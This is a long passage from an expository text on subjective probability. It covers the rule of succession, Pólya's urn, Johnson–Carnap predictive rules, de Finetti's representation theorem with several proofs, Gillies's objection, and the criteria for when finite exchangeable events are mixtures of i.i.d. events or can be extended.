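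Repeating this step shows that for any n of the events, Q(r, n) is 1/(n + 1). The predictive formula then becomes

(r + 1)/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) = (r + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous in the eighteenth century. It gives Clara's 4/5 after three successes in three trials and 8/12 after seven in ten.

Textbooks usually derive the rule from an endless sequence of tosses with an unknown chance of heads, where all values of the chance are equally probable. The derivation above doesn't need an endless sequence or an unknown chance. N doesn't appear in the result, so someone with ten events and someone with a million make the same prediction from the same record. Zabell traces this finite version to Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, likewise treats the uniform distribution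 for the number of successes as a more basic judgement than a uniform distribution for an unknown chance. A person can form an opinion about how many of the next ten patients will recover, and check it later, without having an opinion about a chance that nobody will observe.

The odds form shows that the rule does not require all counts to be equally probable. After r successes in n trials, the prediction is (r + 1)/(n + 2) exactly when she initially considered r and r + 1 successes in n + 1 trials equally probable, whatever probabilities she gave the other counts.

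N does matter if she asks about all the events at once. After n successes in n trials, Clara's probability that all N events occur is 1/(N + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), or (n + 1)/(N + 1). With a million events and a thousand successes so far, the next event has probability 1001/1002, but the probability that all million occur is only about 0.001. The philosopher C. D. Broad used this point in 1918 to argue against the idea that counting instances could make a universal law probable. But the result comes from Clara's initial opinion, not from exchangeability. If she had initially given probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that all million events occur and spread the other 0.9 evenly over the counts, the same thousand successes would have raised her probability that they all occur to about 0.99.

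### Pólya's urn and the Johnson–Carnap assumption

George Pólya's urn model is a physical procedure that produces the rule of succession. The urn starts with one white and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. After n draws, r of them white, the urn holds n + 2 balls, of which r + 1 are white, so the next draw is white with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). The draws are exchangeable for the same reason as draws without replacement, because changing the order of the colours only rearranges the numerators. For example, white, white, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, white, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

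In Pólya's urn, each draw changes the conditions of later draws, whereas no toss of a bent coin with unknown bias affects another. Yet someone who considers all biases equally probable gives every sequence of heads and tails the same probability as the matching sequence of white and black draws. Her predictions change as if the tosses influenced one another, although only her information about the coin changes.

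Starting Pólya's urn with α white and β black balls changes the prediction to

(r + α)/(n + α + β).

The predicted probability, (r + α)/(n + α + β), is a weighted average of the observed frequency r/n and the initial probability α/(α + β). The observed frequency has weight n/(n + α + β), and the initial probability has the remaining weight. When α + β is large, a person's predictions change slowly as outcomes are observed. The formula still makes sense when α and β are not whole numbers. It matches Beth's opinion when α and β are both −5, since (r − 5)/(n − 10) is the share of white balls left in her urn. Ann's opinion is the limit as α and β grow together without bound.

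Not every exchangeable opinion leads to such a rule, so an inductive logic that uses it needs another assumption. W. E. Johnson and later the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of his last thirty years on inductive logic, supplied one for events with several possible outcomes, such as throws of a die. They assumed that the probability of a six on the next throw depends only on the number of sixes so far and the number of throws, not on how the other throws divide among the other faces. The usual name for this is Johnson's sufficientness postulate. As Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, sets out the result, exchangeability, the postulate and a positive probability for every finite pattern together imply that the trials are independent or that the prediction for outcome i is

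(n_i + α_i)/(n + Σ_j α_j),

where n_i is the number of times outcome i has come up. The α's are all positive or all negative, and they must be positive if the sequence is endless. Johnson's own proof had gaps, which Zabell closed.

With yes-no events, the postulate adds nothing. Once we know the number of trials and of successes, we know the number of failures as well, so every exchangeable opinion satisfies it. We have to assume something stronger, for instance that for each n the prediction rises or falls by a fixed amount with every extra success. Write it as a_n + b_n r. Since a success and then a failure must be as probable as the reverse, we need

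(a_n + b_n r)(1 − b_(n+1)) = a_(n+1) + b_(n+1) r

for every r. Comparing the terms with r gives b_(n+1) = b_n/(1 + b_n), so if b_n is not zero, 1/b_n grows by exactly 1 with each trial. The constant terms shrink in the same proportion as the b's, and the result is the rule with α and β. If b_n is zero, the events are independent. A person who accepts this assumption therefore has only two numbers left to choose: her initial probability and how far the first outcome moves it.

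Carnap's 1950 system set every α to 1, which gives the rule of succession for yes-no events. He later let the weight of the initial probabilities vary, and finally let the initial probabilities differ between outcomes.

The sufficientness postulate is a substantive restriction when there are more than two outcomes. Huttegger describes Brian Skyrms's example of a wheel of fortune. If the wheel often stops at one place, a reasonable person may also raise her probability for the neighbouring places, but this would violate the postulate. Skyrms drops the postulate and keeps exchangeability by averaging several Johnson–Carnap rules. One place's influence on its neighbours is then temporary, because the growing counts for each place eventually outweigh it.

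### What follows about induction

David Hume's problem of induction is to say what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. De Finetti tried to explain only why a person who has seen the record expects the next event, not why the event will occur. His answer is that the expectation was already part of her initial opinion. On the first day Clara gave probability 1/4 to three successes in three trials and 1/5 to four in four, which commits her to probability 4/5 for a fourth success if she sees three. From the start, her probability for success on the fourth trial was 1/2 without that information and 4/5 given it. De Finetti insisted that she is not correcting a mistaken 1/2 when she moves to 4/5.

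If Clara's probabilities are coherent, she also cannot expect her predictions to rise or fall on average. She knows that after the first event her probability for the next will be either 2/3 or 1/3. She considers these equally likely, and their average is 1/2, her current probability for that event.

This argument does not require her to follow observed frequencies. Beth lowers her prediction after every success, and she is as coherent as Clara. Even when a person learns in the usual direction, a large amount of data does not always bring her prediction close to the observed frequency. Suppose the person who gave equal probability to chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.8 sees 51 heads in 100 tosses. Because there are two more heads than tails, 0.8 is now sixteen times as probable as 0.2. She therefore gives heads on the next toss a probability of 13/17, or about 0.76, although the observed frequency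 is only 0.51. She cannot conclude that the coin's chance is near 0.5, as most people would, because she ruled that out at the start.

The odds form shows that her predictions follow observed frequencies only if she initially considers r + 1 successes about as probable as r, as is often the case for long records. Few people have any reason to find 701 successes in 1,001 trials much more or less probable than 700. After seeing 700 successes in 1,000 trials, people who find those two totals about equally probable will all put the probability of success on the next trial at about 0.7, however much they disagree about, say, the relative probabilities of 200 and 700 successes. De Finetti could therefore explain why people with different opinions come to agree after seeing the same long record, without assuming that they learn a true probability from it.

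Whether this justifies induction depends on whether rationality requires the initial judgement of exchangeability. In his early work, Carnap held that it does, so that someone with no evidence about the order of outcomes ought to assume exchangeability. If he were right, rationality would also require the resulting predictions, at least once he had justified the values of the α's. De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement, and Huttegger stresses that such a judgement presupposes knowledge of the situation instead of arising from ignorance. The predictions are then justified only relative to a person's initial opinion. Someone who accepts the symmetry and the rest of that opinion would be inconsistent if she refused the predictions that follow, but someone who rejects them has no reason to accept those predictions.

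Zabell traces the rule of succession from Bayes, Price and Laplace to Johnson and de Finetti to see what probability can and can't explain about induction. In this history, later writers largely rely on symmetry where earlier ones relied on unknown chances. Anyone who judges past and future trials exchangeable already treats them as alike in every respect that matters to the prediction. A sceptic about induction can coherently refuse to make that judgement. She might judge all trials up to today exchangeable among themselves, judge all later ones exchangeable among themselves, and treat the two groups as independent. No record collected by tonight would then affect her predictions for tomorrow. But exchangeability isn't enough for an inductive prediction, since Ann, Beth and Clara all judge the trials exchangeable and still disagree about whether three successes make a fourth more probable,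 less probable or neither. An inductive prediction also needs a suitable opinion about the number of successes, and coherence doesn't require anyone to hold that opinion or to judge the trials exchangeable.

### Gillies's objection

In *The subjective theory*, the philosopher of science Donald Gillies (2000) accepts that betting is a reasonable measure of many degrees of belief and that coherence leads to the axioms of probability, but he doubts that this is the only kind of probability. Careful tests may show that a die is perfectly balanced, and physics textbooks give the quantities needed to calculate the probability that an atom of a uranium isotope will disintegrate within a year. These look like facts rather than opinions. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti, allowed for objective probabilities alongside degrees of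 belief. De Finetti did not, and he used exchangeability to do without them. He speaks of a person who judges the trials exchangeable, where others speak of independent trials with an unknown objective chance.

Gillies objects that this judgement is safe only if the trials really are independent. Someone who adopts it for dependent trials may predict badly indefinitely, so she must first establish that the trials are objectively independent. Exchangeability would then rest on the notion that de Finetti wanted it to replace.

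His example is a game called red or blue. The score starts at 0, and on each go a fair coin is tossed, adding 1 for heads or subtracting 1 for tails. The go is blue if the new score is zero or more, and red if it is negative. The coin tosses are independent, but the colours are far from independent. On the first two goes, red followed by blue has probability 1/4, while blue followed by red is impossible, because a first head puts the score at 1 and one tail can only bring it back to 0. A player who knows the score can be unsure of the next colour only when the score is 0 or −1, and long runs of one colour are common.

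Suppose a person sees only the colours and judges them exchangeable, with all counts equally probable. The first 700 goes are blue and the next 300 are red, and the score has fallen to −20. The rule of succession gives blue a probability of 701/1002, about 0.7, on the next go, although blue is impossible.

Subjectivists can easily reply if the person knows the rules of the game. A person who knows them will not judge the colours exchangeable, because her probabilities for the first two goes are unequal, and de Finetti never said she should. She can judge the coin tosses exchangeable and calculate the probabilities of the colours from them. Subjectivists can also use weaker symmetry assumptions when each outcome may depend on the one before.

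The case is harder for her if she doesn't know the rules. If she starts out certain that the colours are exchangeable, she won't change her mind by conditioning on any evidence, which is the ordinary way of revising probabilities in de Finetti's theory. Whatever record she sees, the remaining events stay exchangeable for her, because reordering them doesn't change their joint probability with the record. Even a thousand goes in two solid blocks of colour would not make her suspect a pattern. Gillies has identified a real drawback of adopting exchangeability without reservation.

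She can avoid this problem by being less certain at the start. The rules of red or blue give the record of 700 blues and then 300 reds a probability of about two in a million, while exchangeability with equal counts gives it less than 10^−260. If she had given those rules even a billionth of her initial probability, she would now be practically certain of them. Schwarz recommends this kind of mixed initial opinion, which is not exchangeable. To hold it, however, she must have thought of the rules, or of some pattern close to them, before the game began. Gillies's approach has the advantage that a scientist can test and reject the hypothesis of independence before looking for a better one.

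Exchangeability does not require objective independence, however. Draws without replacement from a shuffled urn are dependent by any objective standard. Yet Beth, who knows the contents of her urn, is right to judge the draws exchangeable, and her prediction of 2/7 after three white balls is the one an objectivist would give. She needs to know that the shuffle favours no order over another. Gillies could therefore weaken his condition to require a physical process that gives every reordering the same objective chance. De Finetti could accept all the physical facts about the shuffle as Beth's reasons for her judgement and still deny that an objective chance is among them. The red-or-blue game can't settle that disagreement, because both would tell the player to stop treating the colours as exchangeable once she learns how the game works.

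## What does de Finetti's representation theorem say about an endless sequence?

De Finetti's claim that he could do without objective chances rests on his representation theorem, which concerns an infinite exchangeable sequence, such as endless tosses of a coin. By the theorem, a person who judges the sequence exchangeable has the same probabilities as someone who thinks the events are i.i.d. with an unknown common probability θ and has an opinion about its value.

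More exactly, there is one and only one distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and r, any given pattern with r successes in n trials has probability

∫ θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r) dF(θ).

The integral averages the pattern's i.i.d. probability, θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r), over all values of θ, weighted by F. If F puts all its weight on a few values, the integral is an ordinary sum.

For the person who thought a coin's probability of heads was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, F puts half its weight on each value. Her probabilities for three tosses are as follows.

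| Heads | Each pattern if θ = 0.2 | Each pattern if θ = 0.8 | Average | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.26 | 1 |

*A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) states that a sequence of events is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, and that the mixture is unique. It is easy to show that such a mixture is exchangeable, because i.i.d. events are exchangeable and averaging preserves the symmetry. The converse is surprising, because it applies even to a person who has never thought about θ and has only judged that order doesn't matter.

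### A proof that starts from urns

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, set out a short proof that David Heath and William Sudderth published in 1976. Fix a pattern of n outcomes with r successes, say two heads followed by a tail. Now consider the first N trials, where N is much larger than n, and suppose that exactly k of those N events occur. Given that count, the first n outcomes are like n draws without replacement from an urn with k white balls and N − k black ones. For two heads and a tail, the probability is

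k/N × (k − 1)/(N − 1) × (N − k)/(N − 2).

The person doesn't know k, but she has a probability q_k for each possible count. Her probability for the pattern is therefore the average of this expression over k, weighted by the q_k. The equation is exact for every N ≥ n, and the probability of the pattern is the same whichever N we use.

Suppose instead that each ball goes back into the urn after it is drawn. If y is the proportion k/N of white balls, two heads and a tail now have probability y × y × (1 − y), and the general pattern has probability y^r (1 − y)^(n − r). To see how much difference this makes, number the balls and draw n times with replacement. Any two draws pick the same ball with probability 1/N, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, so the probability that some ball comes up twice is at most

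n(n − 1)/(2N).

When no ball comes up twice, draws with replacement are exactly like draws without replacement. The probability of the pattern can therefore differ between the two methods by at most this bound, whatever the urn contains. For three draws the bound is 3/N, and the actual difference is often much smaller. If half the balls are white, two heads and a tail in a given order have probability 0.1389 without replacement from an urn of ten balls, 0.1251 from an urn of a thousand, and 0.125 with replacement.

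Let F_N be the person's distribution for the proportion of successes in the first N trials, which gives the proportion k/N probability q_k. Then her probability for the pattern is within n(n − 1)/(2N) of the average of y^r (1 − y)^(n − r) under F_N. This gap shrinks to zero as N grows.

We still need to find a limit for the distributions F_N. By Helly's selection theorem, a standard result, F_N approaches a single distribution along infinitely many values of N. For any fixed y, her probabilities that the proportion is at most y lie between 0 and 1, so we can pick infinitely many N along which they converge. From those N we pick infinitely many along which the probabilities also converge at a second value of y, and we continue through all the fractions between 0 and 1. Taking the first N from the first selection, a larger one from the second, and so on gives a list along which the probabilities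 converge at every fraction. The limit's total probability is still 1, because a proportion always stays between 0 and 1.

We call the limit F. Since y^r (1 − y)^(n − r) is continuous in y, its averages under the selected F_N converge to its average under F. The probability of the pattern doesn't change with N, so it equals that average, which is the integral in the theorem. Our choice of F didn't depend on the pattern, so the same F works for all patterns of every length.

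Two examples show how F arises as the limit of F_N. Clara considers all counts equally probable, so her F_N gives probability 1/(N + 1) to each of the proportions 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and in the limit it becomes the uniform distribution. For the person with the values 0.2 and 0.8, F_N has a hump around each value. Each hump has a standard deviation of 0.04 for 100 tosses and 0.004 for 10,000, and in the limit it shrinks to a point.

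The argument requires N to grow without end, and with finitely many events it gives only an approximation. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, gives a version that uses only counting, without integrals. He shows that for any finite list of statements about the events and any margin of error, a finite weighted average of i.i.d. opinions matches the person's probabilities for all those statements to within the margin. The values of θ in that average are the proportions k/N for some large N, and their weights are the person's count probabilities q_k.

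### The parameters as moments

If we apply the theorem to the pattern in which h named events all occur, we get

ω_h = ∫ θ^h dF(θ).

The average of θ^h is called the h-th moment of F, so the joint success probabilities are the moments of F. In the example, ω_1 and ω_2 are 0.5 and 0.34, as before, and ω_3 = (0.008 + 0.512)/2 = 0.26.

This also explains the alternating formula that turns ω's into cell probabilities. Two heads and a tail have probability θ²(1 − θ) = θ² − θ³ for a given θ, and this averages to ω_2 − ω_3 = 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08. For any other pattern, multiplying out the power of 1 − θ and averaging each term gives the probability.

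Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, builds the whole proof on moments. The second moment shows how it works. The proportion of successes in N trials is the sum of N indicators divided by N, so its square is a sum of N² products of two indicators, divided by N². In N(N − 1) of these products the two events are different, and the product has mean ω_2. The other N products are an indicator times itself, which is just the indicator, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. These have mean ω_1. The second moment of F_N is therefore

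ω_2 + (ω_1 − ω_2)/N,

which approaches ω_2 as N grows. With higher powers there are more kinds of repetition, but products that repeat an event still make up a vanishing share of the total. The h-th moment of F_N thus approaches ω_h for every h, and Kirsch obtains F from the convergence of the moments.

The moments also determine F uniquely. Suppose two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 both represent the person's opinion. Both have her ω's as their moments, so they give every polynomial in θ the same average. By a theorem of Karl Weierstrass, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval as closely as we like, so the two distributions also give every continuous function the same average. The distributions are therefore equal, since a continuous function can drop from 1 to 0 as steeply as we like just beyond any chosen value of θ, and its average is then close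 to the probability of all values up to that point. Uniqueness also completes the urn proof, because every convergent selection of the F_N must have the same limit F, so the whole sequence converges to F.

When N exchangeable events belong to an endless exchangeable sequence, their N free parameters are the first N moments of F. Two people whose distributions share those moments assign the same probability to every outcome of any N of the events, but they may disagree about the outcomes of N + 1 events.

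For example, suppose a second person gives weight 0.64 to θ = 0.5 and weight 0.18 to each of θ = 0 and θ = 1. Her first three moments are also 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, so she agrees with the first person on the probability of every pattern of three tosses. But she gives four heads in a row a probability of 0.22, while the first person gives 0.2056. They differ more after seeing one head and one tail. The second person has then ruled out 0 and 1, so she gives two more heads a probability of 0.25. The first person gives 0.34, because one head and one tail favour neither 0.2 nor 0.8 and leave them equally likely.

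Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* how much this can matter in prediction. Predicting the next event requires only the mean of θ given the evidence so far, but predicting a run of k events requires the first k moments. Their example has four components, each with a failure probability of 0.1. If the person is certain that θ is 0.1, the probability that all four fail is 0.0001. If she gives equal probability to 0.01 and 0.19, the mean is still 0.1, but the probability that all four fail is 0.00065, more than six times as high.

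An endless sequence has infinitely many parameters, ω_1, ω_2, ω_3 and so on, which must make the cell probabilities nonnegative for every number of events. Felix Hausdorff showed in 1921 that the parameters do this exactly when they are the moments of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Nonnegative probabilities for the first few events are not enough. For example, the urn with one white and one black ball gives nonnegative probabilities for two draws, with ω_1 = 1/2 and ω_2 = 0, but no distribution with mean 1/2 has a second moment of 0.

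### What becomes of the unknown probability

De Finetti rejected the description, often found in textbooks, of a bent coin's tosses as independent with a constant but unknown probability of heads. He took probability to be a person's degree of belief, which can't be unknown to her. Defining probability as a frequency did not help either. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (de Finetti, 1951), he says he never understood what a frequentist could mean by a constant probability from trial to trial, since a frequency belongs to a whole collection of trials. The tosses also aren't independent for someone who learns from them, so in his view only exchangeability remains.

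The theorem lets him keep the textbook calculations without the textbook description. Suppose the first three tosses are heads. Someone who speaks of an unknown probability uses F as a prior distribution, her opinion about θ before she sees any data. She multiplies the weight of each θ by the probability it gives to the data, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Three heads are 64 times as probable if θ is 0.8 as if it is 0.2, so the new weights are 64/65 and 1/65, and heads on the fourth toss has probability

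(64/65) × 0.8 + (1/65) × 0.2 = 0.791.

De Finetti can instead divide her probability of four heads by her probability of three, which gives ω_4/ω_3 = 0.2056/0.26 = 0.791. This second calculation uses only the probabilities of tosses, and people can make bets on tosses that can be settled. The theorem ensures that it always agrees with the first calculation.

F is the limit of a person's opinions about the proportion of heads in longer and longer runs, so it has a meaning in terms of tosses. The person in the example can hold such opinions without any notion of chance. For a thousand tosses, she gives a probability of almost 1/2 to a total between 150 and 250 heads, almost 1/2 to a total between 750 and 850, and practically none to the rest.

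She is also committed to expecting the frequency to settle down, although she doesn't know where. If we compare the proportion of successes in the first N trials with the proportion in the first M, where M is larger, and expand the square as before, the mean squared difference is

(ω_1 − ω_2)(1/N − 1/M).

With ω_1 = 0.5 and ω_2 = 0.34, the proportion of successes in the first thousand tosses typically differs from that in the first million by only about 0.013. This follows from exchangeability alone. McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), a set of teaching notes, gives the stronger result that the proportion converges to a limit with probability 1. The unknown θ is that limiting frequency, and F is her opinion about it. After she has seen some data, her revised distribution is likewise the limit of her opinions about the proportion of successes in a long run of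 future trials. So there is something she doesn't know after all, but it is a fact about the results rather than a probability.

A critic can object that nobody ever observes a limiting frequency. De Finetti himself had used this point against von Mises, and Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, reports that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought infinite sequences had no place in discussions of how to apply probability. The objection is weaker against de Finetti than against von Mises, because de Finetti doesn't define probability by the limit. He starts from her probabilities for finite patterns, and F summarises them. Vovk adds that the theorem can apply to real data if nobody fixes the number of observations in advance, since the sequence could then always continue. But she must then judge all the possible later observations exchangeable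 too, which is a stronger commitment than judging ten tosses exchangeable.

A believer in objective chance can accept every step of the proof and read F as the person's opinion about the coin's chance of heads. This reading and de Finetti's give the same probability to every finite pattern, so the person's bets on the tosses can't show which one she holds. De Finetti showed that the calculations of statistics don't require objective chances, but he didn't prove that there are none. His opponent may still appeal to an objective chance to explain why the frequency of heads settles where it does. The theorem has no bearing on that explanation, because it concerns a person's opinions about the coin.

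### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine F. Every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 gives an exchangeable sequence, so exchangeability rules out none of them. In a 1951 paper replying to the statistician Maurice Kendall, de Finetti rejected the common suggestion that a person who knows nothing about θ should use the uniform distribution. He argued that a uniform distribution is as definite an opinion as any other, and that holding it is different from having no opinion. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the temperature doesn't therefore believe it is zero, and zero degrees Celsius is a different temperature from zero degrees Fahrenheit.

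The choice of scale causes the same trouble with θ. Someone who spreads her opinion evenly over θ gives heads a probability of 1/2 and two heads in a row a probability of 1/3. But she could as well claim ignorance about how often a pair of tosses comes up heads twice, which is θ², and spread her opinion evenly over that. Two heads in a row then have probability 1/2 and a single head has probability 2/3, so she would bet differently even on the first toss.

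Data don't reveal F either. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that a single sequence reveals only one value of θ, however long she goes on tossing. If the frequency of heads settles at 0.8, she learns that θ is 0.8, but she can't tell from the tosses whether she was right to give that value a weight of one half at the start. This is a serious limitation for someone who hoped to base the prior on experience, but not for de Finetti, who thought there was no right weight to discover.

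The theorem also doesn't show that any actual events are exchangeable. No F can reproduce the opinion of the person who expects wet weather to last, because that opinion depends on the order of wet and dry days. A statistician who assumes that observations are i.i.d. given θ, and then chooses a prior for θ, has already judged the observations exchangeable, even if she didn't notice, and writing that judgement as an integral doesn't make it more reasonable.

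### From events to other quantities

Many observations are not yes-no events. For the throws of a die, the single number θ becomes a list of six probabilities, one for each face. For measurements such as the blood pressures of a series of patients, it becomes a whole distribution Q over the possible values. The representation then has the form

P(X₁ in A₁, …, Xₙ in Aₙ) = ∫ Q(A₁) × … × Q(Aₙ) dμ(Q),

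where μ is the person's opinion about Q. It is as if someone selected a distribution Q according to μ and then drew every observation independently from it. Q is again a limit of observable frequencies, because for each value y, the proportion of patients with a blood pressure of at most y settles down as the series continues.

This opinion is much harder to form, because the person needs a distribution over all possible distributions of blood pressure, rather than over one number between 0 and 1 as with yes-no events. Exchangeability alone doesn't justify considering only a familiar family of distributions, such as the bell-shaped normal curves, so she needs another reason to do that.

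De Finetti proved the theorem for real-valued quantities in his 1937 work. In 1955, Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it to observations in any compact Hausdorff space, a wide class that includes every closed and bounded set of real numbers. They also noted that it holds for any Borel space, and Vovk states the theorem in that form. A space is Borel if one can match its points with those of a suitable set of real numbers while preserving the events that are assigned probabilities. Lists of numbers, infinite sequences of numbers and continuous curves all form Borel spaces, and Hewitt and Savage knew of no space important in applied science that wasn't Borel.

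Some condition of this kind is necessary. The first half of the urn proof works for observations of any sort, because the balls can carry any labels and the chance of drawing the same ball twice doesn't depend on the labels. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman used this comparison of sampling with and without replacement in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) to derive the most general forms of the theorem then known. The difficulty lies in the second half, which requires the distributions for finite runs to have a limit. In 1979 Lester Dubins and Freedman constructed an exchangeable sequence that is not a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Its values lie in a separable metric space, which has a distance between points and a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point. So the theorem can fail even in a separable metric space if the space isn't Borel. This problem never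 arises for yes-no events, because they have only two possible values.

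## What remains of the theorem when there are only finitely many events?

De Finetti's representation can fail for finitely many events. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and someone draws both, one after the other. A is the event that the first ball is white, and B is the event that the second is white. Exactly one of them will occur, and they are equally probable, so they are exchangeable. If they were also a mixture of i.i.d. events, with some distribution F for θ, the probability that both occur would be the average of θ² under F. This probability is 0, and the average of a square is 0 only if the square is 0 with probability 1, so F would have to put all its weight on θ = 0. The probability that neither occurs would be the average of (1 − θ)², which must also be 0, so F would have to put all its weight on θ = 1. F cannot do both, so A and B are not a mixture of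 i.i.d. events.

As Kerns and Székely note, Diaconis used this urn in 1977 to show that the theorem fails for finite sets. The person's opinion makes sense, because she knows what is in the urn and can infer the second colour from the first. But she can't treat the draws as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A first head would be evidence that the coin favours heads, and could never make a second head less probable.

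### Which finite sets are mixtures

Many finite sets of exchangeable events are still mixtures of i.i.d. events. For two events, this is the case exactly when

ω_2 ≥ ω_1².

The condition is necessary because the covariance of the events, ω_2 − ω_1², would be the variance of θ, which can't be negative. It is sufficient because we can let θ be ω_2/ω_1 with probability ω_1²/ω_2, and 0 otherwise. (If ω_1 is 0, neither event can occur and θ = 0 works.) The ratio ω_2/ω_1 is at most 1 because both events together can't be more probable than one of them, and the condition ensures that the probability ω_1²/ω_2 is at most 1. The mean of θ is then ω_1 and the mean of θ² is ω_2, which together determine all four cells. Koolen (2015), in *Exchangeable vs Mixture of IID for a Pair of Binary Outcomes*, derives the same condition from the cell probabilities and notes that the two-ball urn is the exchangeable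 distribution furthest from any mixture.

For the cells, the condition is that P(both) × P(neither) is at least the square of P(A but not B). A similar rule applies to longer sequences. Leonetti (2016), in *Finite partially exchangeable laws are signed mixtures of product laws*, proves that in every mixture of i.i.d. events,

c_k² ≤ c_(k−1) × c_(k+1)

for each k from 1 to N − 1. Suppose the person knows how all the events but two turned out, and k − 1 of them occurred. The inequality means that, for her, success in one of the remaining two events does not make success in the other less probable.

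For three events, these inequalities are also sufficient. The earlier example with count distribution (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) has cell probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.1333 and 0.2. It passes, because 0.1² is less than 0.1 × 0.1333 and 0.1333² is less than 0.1 × 0.2. To find a mixture, we can use a polynomial from de Finetti's first long paper on exchangeability, published in 1930, which Regazzini and Bassetti reproduce. For three events it is

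(ω_2 − ω_1²)x² − (ω_3 − ω_1ω_2)x + (ω_1ω_3 − ω_2²).

In the example, this is proportional to 11x² − 10x + 2, which has roots 0.612 and 0.297. If θ takes these two values with probabilities 0.856 and 0.144, its first three moments are the required 0.5667, 0.3333 and 0.2. The person therefore has the same opinion about the three events as someone who tosses one of two bent coins three times without knowing which coin it is.

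Regazzini and Bassetti state de Finetti's test as requiring all the roots to lie between 0 and 1, but the weights must also be nonnegative. For example, weights of 1.1 on θ = 0.5 and −0.1 on θ = 0.3 give three exchangeable events with positive probability in every cell. The polynomial has roots 0.5 and 0.3, but the covariance between any two of the events is −0.0044, so the events are not a mixture.

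With three events, checking the covariance is no longer enough. Let A be heads on the first toss of a fair coin, B heads on the second, and C the event that the two tosses differ. These events are exchangeable and any two of them are independent, but all three can't occur together. In a mixture, zero covariance would make θ certain to be 1/2, so all three would occur together with probability 1/8.

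With four events, even Leonetti's inequalities are not enough. Suppose the counts 0 to 4 have probabilities 4/30, 8/30, 6/30, 8/30 and 4/30. The cell probabilities are then 4, 2, 1, 2 and 4 thirtieths, and they satisfy every inequality. Now take the expression (1 − θ)² − 4θ(1 − θ) + θ². Its square is

(1 − θ)⁴ − 8θ(1 − θ)³ + 18θ²(1 − θ)² − 8θ³(1 − θ) + θ⁴.

If the events were a mixture, each product of powers here would average to the probability of a cell, and the whole square would average to (4 − 16 + 18 − 16 + 4)/30 = −1/5. A square can't have a negative average, so the events are not a mixture. Leonetti's general test detects every contradiction of this kind using two matrices computed from the cell probabilities. The events are a mixture exactly when both matrices are positive semidefinite, which means that no such square has a negative average, even after we multiply it by θ, by 1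 − θ or by both.

### Extending a set of events

The two-ball urn also differs from a coin because it allows no third draw. *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2016) calls n exchangeable events N-extendible if they could be the first n of N exchangeable events. They are infinitely extendible if they could begin an infinite exchangeable sequence, which by the representation theorem is true exactly when they are a mixture of i.i.d. events.

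Suppose we add a third event C to the two draws. Exchangeability requires every pair to behave like A and B, so exactly one event of each pair must occur. If A occurs, then B and C both fail, and if A fails, then B and C both occur. Either way, the pair B and C breaks the requirement, so the two draws cannot be extended to even three exchangeable events. Similarly, if someone draws all the balls from an urn containing both colours, the draws cannot be extended by even one event. With one more event, the number that occur among the others would have to be the same whichever event we left out. This is possible only if the events all occur or all fail, which cannot happen when the urn contains both colours.

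As with the lender's borrowers, the common correlation ρ of N exchangeable events is at least −1/(N − 1), because the variance of the count, N ω_1(1 − ω_1)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], can't be negative. Adding events to an exchangeable set leaves ω_1, ω_2 and therefore ρ unchanged if the larger set is also exchangeable, so a set with negative correlation can't be extended to more than 1 + 1/|ρ| exchangeable events in total.

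If ω_1 = 0.5 and ω_2 = 0.2, any two of the events have covariance 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 and each has variance 0.25, so ρ = −0.2 and N is at most 6. Drawing all six balls without replacement from an urn with three white and three black balls reaches this limit. The first two draws are both white with probability 3/6 × 2/5 = 0.2, and exactly three of the six draws are white. Bassan and Scarsini (1998), in *Finite row-column exchangeable arrays*, credit the bound to de Finetti and show that the correlation equals −1/(N − 1) exactly when the total is constant. Kerns and Székely print the bound with a strict inequality and conclude that a correlation of −0.01 allows at most 100 variables, but equality is possible, so the limit is 101.

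The correlation bound is necessary but not always sufficient. Konstantopoulos and Yuan give an exact criterion, which can be stated in terms of bets. If the n events extend to N, then for any bet on the n events, each possible outcome of all N determines the bet's average payoff when n of them are picked at random. By symmetry, the person's fair price for the original bet is a weighted average of these payoffs, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Konstantopoulos and Yuan prove the converse, that an extension exists if no bet's fair price exceeds this limit.

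Suppose a bet on two events pays 1 if exactly one of them occurs. If k of N events occur, a pair picked at random includes exactly one that occurs with probability 2k(N − k)/(N(N − 1)). This probability is largest when k is as close as possible to N/2.

| Number of exchangeable events N | Largest probability that exactly one of a pair occurs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.6 |
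| 7 or 8 | 0.571 |
| endless | 0.5 |

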